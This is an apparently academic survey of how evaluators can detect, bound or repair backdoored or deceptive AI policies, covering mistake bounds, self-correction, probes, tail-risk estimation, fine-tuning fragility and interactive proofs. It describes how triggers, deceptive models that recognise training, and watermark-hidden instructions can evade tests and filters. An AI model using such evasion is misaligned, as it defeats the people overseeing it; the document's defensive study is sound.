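The number of mistakes an adversary can force is the *Littlestone dimension* of the class. To define it, we draw a tree in which every node is an input with one branch for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom matches some rule in the class. An adversary who walks down this tree can declare every prediction wrong and still be consistent with a rule. If the true rule is in the class, Littlestone's optimal learner never makes more mistakes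 than the dimension. It splits the remaining rules by the label they give the new input and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one.

Rules with at most one unsafe input have a Littlestone dimension of 1. The learner predicts "safe" until it makes a mistake, which identifies the unsafe input. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, but an adversary can run a binary search against the learner by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. This forces 19 mistakes for payments in whole euros up to a million and 26 for payments in cents. If amounts can be any real number, there is no limit on the number of mistakes.

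In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply this measure to language models. They treat a model's answer to a restricted request as a series of predictions about which tokens belong to a safe answer, so the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe answers limits the number of mistakes. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, even given a complete table of the class. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that evaluators may be unable to predict when alignment will fail, but that attackers face the same difficulty if developers keep the safe answers secret.

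This seems a weak reason for comfort. An attacker needs only one prompt that works and can find it without computing the Littlestone dimension. Spelda and Stritecky describe automated searches that find such prompts. The result is also less discouraging for evaluators than it sounds. A class of N rules has a dimension of at most log₂ N, because every path in the tree needs its own rule, so a rough upper limit is easy to get. Evaluators can also use random tests to bound a finished model's failure rate without computing the dimension.

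Making few mistakes helps little if a single one is catastrophic. Learners that "know what they know" must never give a wrong label, but they may answer "I don't know", after which they are shown the correct label. This can require an enormous number of abstentions. If one reference code in 2^40 might be unsafe, the learner has to abstain on every new code until it sees the unsafe one.

Goldwasser and colleagues mention earlier work on trading mistakes against abstentions. A small example shows how much allowing one mistake can reduce abstentions. Suppose there are a million possible rules. When the remaining rules disagree about an input and the smaller group contains at least 1,000 rules, the learner abstains, and the correct answer then eliminates at least 1,000 of them. When the smaller group contains fewer than 1,000, the learner gives the larger group's answer. If that answer is wrong,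 fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the learner abstains from then on whenever they disagree. It makes at most one mistake and abstains at most about 2,000 times, whereas a learner that may never be wrong could have to abstain almost a million times.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has to act at every step but can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Ideally, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help would both approach zero as T grows.

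Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, meaning that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action in the present one. This assumption alone doesn't guarantee safety if the agent asks too few questions. Their counterexample divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, and makes a wrong action only slightly dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. In this construction, its chance of survival is at most about one in 77,000, although the mentor always survives. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the worst-case regret approaches 1.

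The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can only choose a fairly spread-out distribution for each input, instead of the exact input. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At random steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of candidates whose action differs from the mentor's, which keeps mistakes rare. At other steps it picks a candidate according to the weights. It follows that candidate if the mentor has taken the same action on a nearby input, which keeps any mistake mild, and otherwise asks the mentor.

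The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input features grows. With n features, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million invoices, these expressions give a regret of 1% and 100,000 questions with one feature, and a regret of 52% and about 720,000 questions with ten.

Local generalisation is also a strong assumption when a fraudster writes the inputs. A forged invoice may differ from a genuine one by a single digit in the account number, and the mentor's decision to pay the genuine invoice is then a bad guide to handling the forged one. The assumption can still hold under a similarity measure that places the two invoices far apart. Plaut and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. Without one, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and no agent that asks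 the mentor only occasionally can avoid every mistake, even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are spread out.

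## Can a policy be made safe without detecting whether it is unsafe?

An agent that can ask a mentor has a trusted source of answers. An evaluator with no such source can sometimes get trustworthy answers from the suspect policy without learning whether anyone tampered with it, much as hand-washing removes germs without detecting them. Kaneko calls this kind of defence the natural response when an evaluator cannot get representative examples of triggers.

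### Repairing an adder

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on *self-correction*, an idea from the 1980s. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (wrapping round at n, as a clock does at 12) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random.

To find x + y, the evaluator draws a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two answers. If all three answers are right, u cancels out and the result is x + y. Each answer is right about 85% of the time, so a round succeeds about 61% of the time (0.85³). The evaluator repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer. After 101 rounds the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and after 301 rounds less than once in 10,000.

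The example depends on the errors being scattered at random. A malicious maker could make the program wrong on every sum that starts with one particular x. That affects only one input in n, but the question "x + u" would then fail in every round. The evaluator can prevent this by drawing two random numbers, asking for (x + u) + (y + v) and for u + v, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Each question is now a completely random pair, so a round succeeds at least 70% of the time wherever the maker put the errors. (An evaluator who can subtract hardly needs an adding machine, but the trick also works for functions that are hard to compute.)

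One such case is a polynomial of degree d in many variables, again in modular arithmetic with a large prime modulus. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes the method. The evaluator draws a random line through the input it cares about and asks the policy for the polynomial's value at d + 1 other points on the line. Along the line, the polynomial has only one variable, so d + 1 correct answers determine its value at the original input. Each point on its own is a uniformly random input, so if the policy errs on at most a share 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all the answers are right at least two thirds of the time. For a quadratic function, the method needs three questions and allows an error rate of up to one in nine.

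A policy cannot distinguish any single one of these questions from an ordinary input, because both have the same distribution. A policy with memory might detect that several inputs lie on a line, so the evaluator should put each question to a fresh copy of the policy.

### What counts as a repair

Goldwasser and colleagues define security through *canonicalisation*, which means replacing the maker's choice of model with a standard one. For each task, the evaluator fixes a *canonical distribution* of clean models, such as those an honest training run would produce. This distribution may depend on the task but not on the maker's model. A mitigation method is secure if, given any model with an error rate of at most some ε₀, it outputs a model that has an error rate of at most ε₁ and is distributed almost exactly like a canonical model.

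In the strictest version, "almost exactly" means within a total variation distance of some tiny μ. The outputs for an honest model and a tampered one are then within 2μ of each other, so the maker can change the probability of any outcome by at most 2μ, even if it also chooses the invoice.

The evaluator doesn't have to trust the maker about the error rate, because it can estimate that rate with random tests. But it must assume that the task belongs to a suitable class, which it usually cannot check.

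A canonical answer can also be wrong. If an honestly trained assistant would mishandle new foreign suppliers, the repaired one will too. Repair can also remove a safeguard. Suppose the right decisions follow a simple rule except for one blacklisted account. The canonical model may apply that rule to every account, in which case the repair removes the blacklist along with any backdoor.

A *global mitigator* outputs an entire clean model. A *local mitigator* takes one input and returns only the answer a clean model would give. Both must use far fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the evaluator could discard the suspect model and train a replacement.

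### Three kinds of task that allow it

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that mitigation is possible for three classes of task. All three require inputs that are uniformly distributed, either over all combinations of n yes/no features or over a convex region of n numerical features.

| True labels are close to | What the method repairs | Cost of repair | Cost of learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
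| A Fourier-heavy function | The whole model | Polynomial time, plus some trusted labels | For rules of degree log n, about n^(log n) time with known methods |
| A linear function | One answer | A number of queries that doesn't grow with n, and no labels | On the order of n labels |
| A polynomial of degree d | One answer | Queries proportional to d, and no labels | At least n^Ω(d) labels |

If we write yes and no as 1 and −1, any function of yes/no features is a weighted sum of parity functions. The function is *Fourier-heavy* if every nonzero weight is at least some threshold τ in size. Suppose the right decision depends on three of 1,000 features, but nobody knows which three. Every nonzero weight in the true rule is then at least 1/4 in size. Changing a share η of the answers moves each weight by at most 2η, so a suspect model that is wrong on 2% of inputs has weights within 0.04 of the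 true ones. Parities with nonzero weight in the true rule therefore have weights of at least 0.21 in size in the suspect model, and all others have at most 0.04.

The *Goldreich–Levin algorithm* can find all the heavy parities by querying the model. It splits the parities into groups, estimates each group's total squared weight, discards the light groups and splits the rest again. With a cut-off of 1/8, it finds the same list whatever the maker did. The evaluator then estimates the weights of the parities on that list from trusted labelled examples, so the maker cannot influence those weights either.

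For yes/no answers, the published theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or one in 2,304 here, because Goldwasser and colleagues derive it from a result about numerical answers. The difference between this limit and the one from the direct argument matters more for complicated rules. If the decision depends on ten of 1,024 features, τ is 1/512. The theorem then allows one error in 38 million inputs, while the direct argument allows about one in 3,000 if the labels follow the rule exactly.

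For a linear function, such as a risk score that is a weighted sum of features, the local mitigator also uses a line through the input. Suppose the suspect model gives a score of 32 at the point on the line at distance 6 from the input, and 40 at distance 10 in the same direction. The score rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the repaired score at the input is 20. The evaluator repeats this on other random lines and takes the median of the repaired scores.

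Choosing the points is harder than in modular arithmetic, because points spaced evenly along the line are not uniformly distributed over the region. With many features, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Goldwasser and colleagues give a sampling method that corrects for this, but the two points then tend to be at similar distances from the input, so a small error in either answer causes a large error in the estimate. With 100 features, the basic method gets within one euro of the right value only if the model is accurate to a twentieth of a cent on most inputs.

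The maker can still choose where the repaired answer falls within that one-euro margin. If the assistant pays whenever the score is below a threshold, the maker can therefore decide borderline cases. The evaluator can limit this influence by rounding the answer to a coarse grid with a random offset. With a grid spacing of ten euros, the maker can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%, but the error may reach eleven euros. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method also uses trusted samples to remove any systematic bias the maker introduced.

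For polynomials over real numbers, errors grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. Some growth is unavoidable if the mitigator must recover the true value from queries alone. For example, suppose that on a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, one function is zero everywhere and another equals (1 − r²)² at distance r from the centre. They differ by 1 at the centre, but at a random point they differ by less than 0.0001, except with probability e^(−50). A model that always answers zero is therefore extremely accurate for both functions, and the mitigator cannot learn which value at the centre is right, however many times it queries the model.

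### Why the task needs structure

No mitigator can beat relearning on every distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. If a mitigator did work on every distribution, giving it a perfectly honest model would make it a learner that can choose its own questions and always gets correct answers.

A learner that works for every distribution doesn't need to query the suspect model. It can draw a large random sample of labelled inputs, treat that sample as the whole distribution, and answer each query by looking it up there. The learner then finds a rule that does well on the sample, and if the sample is large enough, the rule also does well in general. The required sample size is proportional to the VC dimension and to 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. Random examples can therefore replace the queries, so access to the suspect model saves very little data.

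This argument fails if the method only has to work for uniformly distributed inputs, since a finite sample is far from uniform. But a fixed input distribution is not enough unless the labels have some structure. If the right answer for each reference code is an independent coin flip, the answers for other codes give no information about any one code's answer, so if the maker changes a single answer, the evaluator has no way to recover the right one.

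### Who picks the task and who picks the input

The run-time detection game of Christiano and colleagues makes nearly the opposite assumptions.

| | Run-time detection game | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Chosen by the attacker | Chosen by nature |
| Input to be judged | Drawn at random | Chosen by the attacker |
| Evaluator's access | Full description of the policy, no trusted labels | Answers only, sometimes with trusted labels |
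| True labels | Match a function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
| Aim | Recognise a changed answer | Give an answer the maker cannot influence |

Repair better models a fraudster who writes the invoice, or a deceptive policy with its own fixed set of triggers, but it needs a much stronger assumption about the task. With unlimited computing time, detection works for any class whose VC dimension is small compared with 1/ε, while repair works only for tasks with a known way to rebuild one answer from others.

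### Why averaging over nearby inputs is not enough

*Randomised smoothing* is a more widely applicable technique that also wraps a model without inspecting it. The evaluator runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann explain that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the same answer 90% of the time, the smoothed answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every input within a distance of 1.28σ of the original.

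Smoothing can defeat a backdoor that depends on a tiny change to the input, such as the last digits of an amount. But it guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the answer. A malicious maker can corrupt the policy's answers for a chosen invoice and every input near it, and smoothing will then return the wrong answer and certify it as stable.

Random tests would not reveal the corrupted neighbourhood. If the inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball half as wide around the centre contains only 2^(−100) of the volume, so corrupting all of it has no measurable effect on accuracy. Self-correction avoids this problem because its questions are spread over the whole input distribution. To control the answers, the maker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, which ordinary accuracy tests would detect.

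### Can mitigation succeed where detection fails?

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares defence by detection with defence by mitigation. In its setting, the defender trains the model honestly, and the attacker studies it and then sends a batch of inputs designed to make it fail. A defence by detection must flag such a batch, while a defence by mitigation may either flag it or answer it with a different model.

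When every input has exactly one right answer, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A detector counts as a mitigator because mitigators are allowed to flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares its answers with the original model's and flags the batch if they disagree on more than a 4ε fraction of it. On ordinary inputs, the model and the mitigator each usually err on at most 2ε of the batch, so they rarely disagree on more than 4ε. If the model errs on more than 7ε and there is no flag, the mitigator must have erred on more than 3ε, which its guarantee makes unlikely.

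The argument fails when two different answers to the same input can both be correct. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind that allows mitigation but not detection. Each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer must prove a somewhat higher level. The proofs require digital signatures that are only available from training samples. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new inputs until it fails, then encrypts the input it failed on. The encrypted input looks like any other, so no detector can flag it. But a defender who trained on K samples can still answer correctly by collecting on the order of √K fresh samples after the input arrives. If K is a million, that is on the order of a thousand.

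A similar task uses computing time instead of samples. If training takes S steps and the attacker also has on the order of S steps, the defender can answer correctly with about √S further steps at run time, but every defence that fixes its model beforehand is vulnerable to attack. For tasks with a single right answer, extra computation at run time does not make defence possible where detection is impossible, because the detector can run the same computation and flag any disagreement with the model's answer.

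So a little computation after the input arrives can achieve what a fixed model cannot. But both tasks are artificial, and the proofs need several strong cryptographic assumptions. They also assume an honest trainer, so they don't show that extra computation would make a tampered policy safe. A tampered policy might use it to check whether its trigger has appeared.

### What about open-ended behaviour?

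The repair theorems cover very little of what a language model does, mainly because they require structure that natural language is not known to have. A function is *randomly self-reducible* if its value at any input can be calculated from its values at other inputs that are each uniformly random. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for such relations automatically. The basic version, which uses linear regression, found them for 43 of 80 functions, including the first known relation for the sigmoid function. A later version with language-model agents found them for 64. But all 80 are mathematical functions with exact formulas, and Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

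Some parts of a policy's work might be made safe without detecting whether the policy is unsafe. With a fixed price list, an invoice's total is a linear function of the quantities, so an evaluator could correct a suspect assistant's totals using its answers for random other quantities. But answers about random other suppliers don't establish whether a particular supplier is genuine, and that is the decision a fraudster wants to influence.

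The definition of canonicalisation compares distributions, so in principle it could apply to tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing emails or plans. But the known methods combine answers by voting, averaging or taking a median, and there is no comparable way to combine five different plans. The evaluator must also be able to measure the policy's error rate, which requires someone who can recognise a bad plan.

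An evaluator could instead rewrite each input before the policy sees it, to try to destroy any trigger. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this can fail too. Their argument uses *watermarking*, which hides a signal in the random choices a model makes when it writes text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to hide a harmful instruction in an innocent-looking prompt. The instruction then survives any efficient filter that makes only those edits, and a language model built for the purpose can read and follow it.

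This result applies to specially constructed models, and it depends on sufficiently robust watermarks, which are still hard to build with full proofs. It also requires innocent prompts to vary widely, because the instruction is hidden in that variation. The invoice company could exploit this requirement by passing on only an amount, a date and a supplier number from a fixed list. That leaves much less room for a hidden message, though a particular amount could still be a trigger. This approach doesn't work for an assistant that has to read free text.

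## What do the weights, the training record or a proof from the developer add?

When a policy's answers are not enough to judge or repair it, an evaluator can ask the developer for the weights, the training record, or a proof that the policy does what the developer claims.

### Why the weights alone do not settle the question

An evaluator with the weights could in principle work out what the policy does on every input, which is impossible for programs in general. By *Rice's theorem* (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

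To see why, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever makes a wrongful payment. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P in isolation, so that P itself cannot pay anyone, and then makes a wrongful payment if P finishes. The new program makes a wrongful payment exactly when P finishes, so the algorithm could tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

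The theorem applies only to programs with no limit on time and memory. It does not cover a neural network that reads an invoice of limited length and answers after a fixed number of steps. An evaluator could check such a network by trying every possible invoice, and the obstacle is how long this would take.

A logical formula can be made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄", all of which must hold. A small network can take the values of the variables as input and pay exactly when every clause holds, using one neuron to check each clause and another to check that they all hold. An evaluator who wants to know whether this network ever pays must therefore determine whether any values satisfy the formula. This problem is *NP-complete*, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

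NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method could still work quickly on most networks people train. An evaluator can also reject every policy it fails to verify, and a developer who wants approval can build a policy that is easy to check. The hardness result matters most when whoever builds the policy wants it to be hard to check, as in the extreme case of the undetectable backdoors cryptographers have constructed.

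Yao (2025) draws much stronger conclusions in *The Alignment Trap*, but only some of them follow. (This is not the Yao of the minimax principle.) One theorem is about deciding whether a policy with m yes/no inputs has a failure rate below some threshold smaller than 2^−m. This is as hard as checking that a formula holds for all values of its variables. The proof works because a single unsafe input already puts the failure rate above such a threshold.

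But Yao also calls it intractable to check that a system makes fewer than one error in a million. At that threshold, the proof covers only formulas with up to 19 variables, and a computer can try all 524,288 combinations in a moment. Random tests also work if the evaluator accepts a small risk of error. Passing three million of them gives 95% confidence, and a policy that fails once in 100 million inputs would pass them all 97% of the time.

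Yao is right that every finite list of tests misses some unsafe policy, if the policies are flexible enough to fail on a single untested input. Three other claims are much weaker:

- Robustly safe networks supposedly have zero volume in the space of all weights. But the proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights. If a network's margin is larger than required, every network with nearly the same weights is also safe, and these networks have a positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies met a hazard limit of 1%.
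- Only one function out of 2^(2^m) is supposedly safe. This assumes that there is exactly one safe function, and it would only matter if training picked functions at random. Correct addition is also one function among an astronomical number, and every calculator computes it.
- For any list of alignment techniques, there is supposedly a policy that none of them can align. A technique that replaces every policy with one that refuses everything is a counterexample, unless the technique also has to keep the policy useful.

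### Reading the policy's internal state with a probe

An evaluator that only wants to estimate the risk in use may not need to verify the whole policy. It could train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations on an input and predicts whether a trigger is present. The probe's sensitivity is the share of triggers it flags, and its specificity is the share of ordinary inputs it leaves unflagged. Srivastava measures the probe's quality by γ, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses has γ = 0.

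According to Srivastava, (18/(γ²ε_R²))·log(12/η) inputs from use, and as many from tests, are enough to estimate the risk in use to within ε_R with probability at least 1 − η. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 90%, γ is 0.89, and an estimate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1.25 million inputs of each kind. The formula doesn't depend on the rarity of triggers in tests, which was the main problem for black-box evaluators.

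However, the proof mistakenly leaves out how common triggers are when it corrects the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs. For the invoice assistant, which fails on 5% of invoices in use, the proof's formulas give a risk of −3.7%, no matter how many invoices the evaluator has.

The part that estimates how common triggers are is correct, and it is enough for the invoice assistant, because every failure has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0. The probe flags 5.45% of the invoices in use. Subtracting the 1% expected from false alarms and dividing by 0.89 gives 5%. A standard bound shows that about 23,300 invoices from use are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. An accountant who checked invoices directly would need about 18,400, so the probe saves the accountant's work but doesn't reduce the number of invoices needed.

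The method needs inputs from actual use. If the evaluator has to use a substitute distribution, the estimate's error can grow by up to the total variation distance between the substitute and the actual distribution.

The estimate also depends on knowing the probe's sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity is actually 98%, the estimate for the invoice assistant rises from 5% to 6.1%. If the probe misses all of this maker's triggers, the estimate is about zero. To measure sensitivity, the evaluator needs examples of the triggers the probe is meant to find. Researchers can measure it on backdoors they planted themselves, but a probe that finds those may miss others.

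### The probability of an output that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a way to use the weights that needs no examples of failure. The proposal responds to weaknesses in adversarial training. Users may try inputs that the red team (the people or programs that search for failures) never considered, and attackers may search with more resources than the red team. A model may also recognise when it is being trained. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

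The proposal is to treat the red team as a random process that produces inputs, and to estimate how likely each input is to cause a catastrophe. If the probability is one in a trillion, a billion attempts will find nothing 99.9% of the time. But even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognising training should occasionally fail to recognise it, while a benign model would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. An evaluator who could estimate such tiny probabilities, even roughly, might therefore be able to tell the two models apart.

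Suppose a detector counts an action as catastrophic only if 20 measurements of it are all too large. For each measurement, the evaluator finds a feature inside the policy that makes it too large, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−40, which the evaluator can calculate without ever observing one. But assuming independence is risky when someone may have planted a trigger, because a single hidden condition could switch on all 20 features together, and the true probability could then be as high as one in 100.

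A more systematic method approximates the activations in each layer of the network by a multivariate normal distribution, which records their averages and how they vary together. It calculates the best normal approximation for each layer from the one for the layer before, until it reaches the detector's output.

The Alignment Research Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed, because each step discards information about how the network computed its values. In an example by Thomas Read, the first layer computes a complicated yes/no function of the input and passes on both the answer and the input. The second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

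The method also assigns probability to combinations of activations that no input could produce, so its estimates are wrong for any network that contains a check for such combinations. If it assigned probability only to combinations that some input could produce, its estimate would have to be zero whenever it can't determine whether an unsafe input exists.

Computing accurate estimates is at least NP-hard in general, so the Alignment Research Center hopes only for estimates good enough to reveal a policy that sometimes deliberately causes harm.

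The evaluator also needs a program that recognises catastrophic actions. By default, this would be a weaker, trusted AI system that gets more time than the policy, can question the policy and can run experiments. It doesn't have to catch every catastrophe. If it recognises one in a thousand, the estimated risk is a thousand times too low but still above zero. However, if the policy can find harmful actions that the weaker system can never recognise, the policy can look perfectly safe.

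### How well such estimates work so far

Wu and Hilton's search methods beat their activation methods, but many of the estimates were exactly zero, which their measure of accuracy could not handle. They therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real evaluator doesn't know the true probabilities. They compared the methods on the same models and inputs, using a measure that can handle zeros.

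The search methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs, which is one of the worst errors in a safety evaluation. The method that recombines two parts of the internal state avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these outputs.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It fits a distribution to the activations, draws samples from it and keeps those that come closest to producing the output. It then copies these samples, moves the copies slightly at random and selects again with a stricter threshold. If one in ten samples passes at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 10^−8.

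This method was less biased than the recombining method, but its errors varied more from one output to another. It did best, or tied for best, when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, the recombining method did better because it tends to overestimate. That second case is probably more relevant to an evaluator who worries about catastrophes. Some of the new method's estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution missed the extremes of the real one.

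Wu and Hilton note that the harmful behaviour people worry about would probably involve long sequences of text or actions, not a single token. They still prefer methods based on activations, because a developer who trains a policy to lower the estimate from such a method might also reduce failures that nobody has found. Training against the estimate from a search method is essentially adversarial training on the inputs that the search found.

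According to Eric's *ARC progress update* (2025), the Alignment Research Center has since adopted the more concrete goal of predicting neural networks' outputs better than random sampling can. The Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a network that gives a certain output only if three independent conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one in a million inputs, it takes about 10^18 samples to see the output, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

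*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for simple networks with random weights. It calculates the average output from the weights without running the network, and for wide networks the result is more accurate than an estimate from sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The harder next step is to follow the network through training.

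### When a harmless update changes the policy

So far, the evaluator has judged a policy that stays fixed, but the invoice company will probably fine-tune its assistant on its own records. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that tests before such an update can't guarantee safety after it. Two models with different weights can give the same output for every input, so even unlimited black-box queries couldn't distinguish them before the update. Because their weights differ, the same update can change their behavior differently. One may stay safe while the other gives a forbidden answer after a single training step on harmless data. Under mild conditions, this is possible for any forbidden answer and any update data.

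To test this, Bakman and colleagues trained language models to be fragile in this way. They then gave each model one training step on harmless data and measured how often it answered harmful requests safely. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama on one set of requests.

| Data used for the single step | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
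| The instructions used to make the model fragile | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The same kind of update also made fragile models reveal private information they had previously withheld. In theory, the amount of misbehaviour a model can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of spare parameters it has, and the results of an experiment with adapters of different sizes were roughly consistent with this. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. Their fragile models didn't behave exactly like the ordinary ones before the update, so a thorough enough test might have found a difference.

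An evaluator with the weights and the update data can apply the update and test the resulting model, which is again a fixed policy. An evaluator who doesn't know the data has to guess it. One who tried only the mathematics problems would have seen 92% safe answers and might have approved the fragile model. A company without the weights can draw fresh random tests after every update, but this becomes impractical for an assistant that keeps learning while it works.

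### What the training record rules out

The weights determine what the policy does, but they don't show how they were produced. That history can matter a great deal when the evaluator can't work out the policy's behaviour directly. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a policy that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula.

Suppose the formula has 100 variables and 600 clauses, each with three different variables. Any given input satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 600 with probability (7/8)^600 if the clauses are independent. Multiplying this by the 2^100 possible inputs gives an average of about 1/49,000 unsafe inputs per formula. So if the record shows that the formula was random, the chance that it has any unsafe input is at most about 1 in 49,000. But if the maker first picked an input and then chose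 only clauses that it satisfies, an unsafe input certainly exists. A computer could probably solve a formula of this size, but the same reasoning applies to formulas too large to solve.

A trained network's weights are not random, so an estimate that treats them as random would be very inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to start with an estimate for random weights and revise it as training changes them, using the same information that training used. ARC still lacks the tools to identify structure as training adds it to the weights and to use that structure to improve the estimate.

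An evaluator with a complete training record can rerun the training and compare the resulting weights with the developer's. If they match, nobody altered the developer's weights after training. But a full rerun takes as much computation as the original training, and small differences between computers can prevent an exact match.

Checking only parts of the training takes less compute but is a much weaker test. Suppose the developer saved the weights at regular intervals, dividing the training into 1,000 stretches, and the evaluator reruns ten of them at random. The evaluator has about a 97% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 300 stretches, but only a 1% chance if the developer cheated in just one.

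The record must also show where the random numbers came from, because tampering with them is enough to hide a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. The evaluator can prevent this by supplying the numbers itself after the developer has committed to the data and code. The developer must not be allowed to keep restarting with new numbers until it likes the result.

If the attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, the training record contains the triggering examples that the evaluator would otherwise lack. They may still be hard to find. If 250 of 10 million examples are poisoned, a reviewer who recognises every poisoned example has to check about 120,000 examples at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

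Even if the training record is perfect, honest training on honest data could still have produced an unsafe policy, such as one that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The record would show what the model could have learned about RSA-2048, but not whether the model uses that knowledge.

### Proofs from an untrusted developer

The developer usually has more data and computing time than the evaluator and knows the policy better, but it may lie. In an *interactive proof*, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim by answering questions. A verifier that asks partly random questions can check some claims that it could not work out alone.

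The *sum-check protocol*, from 1990, can even prove that a policy has no unsafe inputs, if the policy is a known logical circuit. The circuit is first rewritten as a polynomial, using arithmetic modulo a large prime, that equals 1 on unsafe inputs and 0 on safe ones. This may require extra variables for the circuit's intermediate steps. The developer then claims that the polynomial's sum over all inputs is 0.

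1. The developer sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which should be the sum over all values of the other variables.
2. The evaluator checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The evaluator replaces the first variable with a random number, and the polynomial's value at that number becomes the new claim.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end, the evaluator calculates one value of the original polynomial and compares it with the last claim.

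If the original claim is false, the developer has to send a false polynomial to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D numbers, so after the random number is chosen, the next claim is almost certainly false too. With 40 variables, degree 100 and a prime near 2^61, the probability that the evaluator accepts a false claim is less than one in 100 trillion. The evaluator has little to compute, but the developer has to add up about a trillion terms, and each extra variable doubles that number. For inputs as long as real invoices, no developer could do it.

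Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) apply interactive proofs to learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. The developer claims that its rule has nearly the lowest error rate of any rule in a known class. The evaluator has some labelled random inputs and can question the developer. If the developer is honest, the evaluator should end up with a nearly optimal rule. If the developer lies, the evaluator must, with high probability, either notice or still end up with such a rule.

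About 740 labelled samples are enough to estimate the error of one proposed rule to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the VC dimension d of its class. It is harder to establish that no other rule in the class is much better, which can take a number of samples proportional to d without the developer's help. For one particular class, Goldwasser and her co-authors show that this help reduces the number to about √d, ignoring logarithms. With d = 10,000, that is on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000.

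They also give a protocol for rules that combine a small number of parity functions. The developer can ask for the correct label of any input, while the evaluator only has labels for random ones. The evaluator mixes inputs whose labels it already knows into its questions, so a developer who often lies will probably get caught. For another class of rules, however, verification takes almost as many samples as learning, even with the developer's help.

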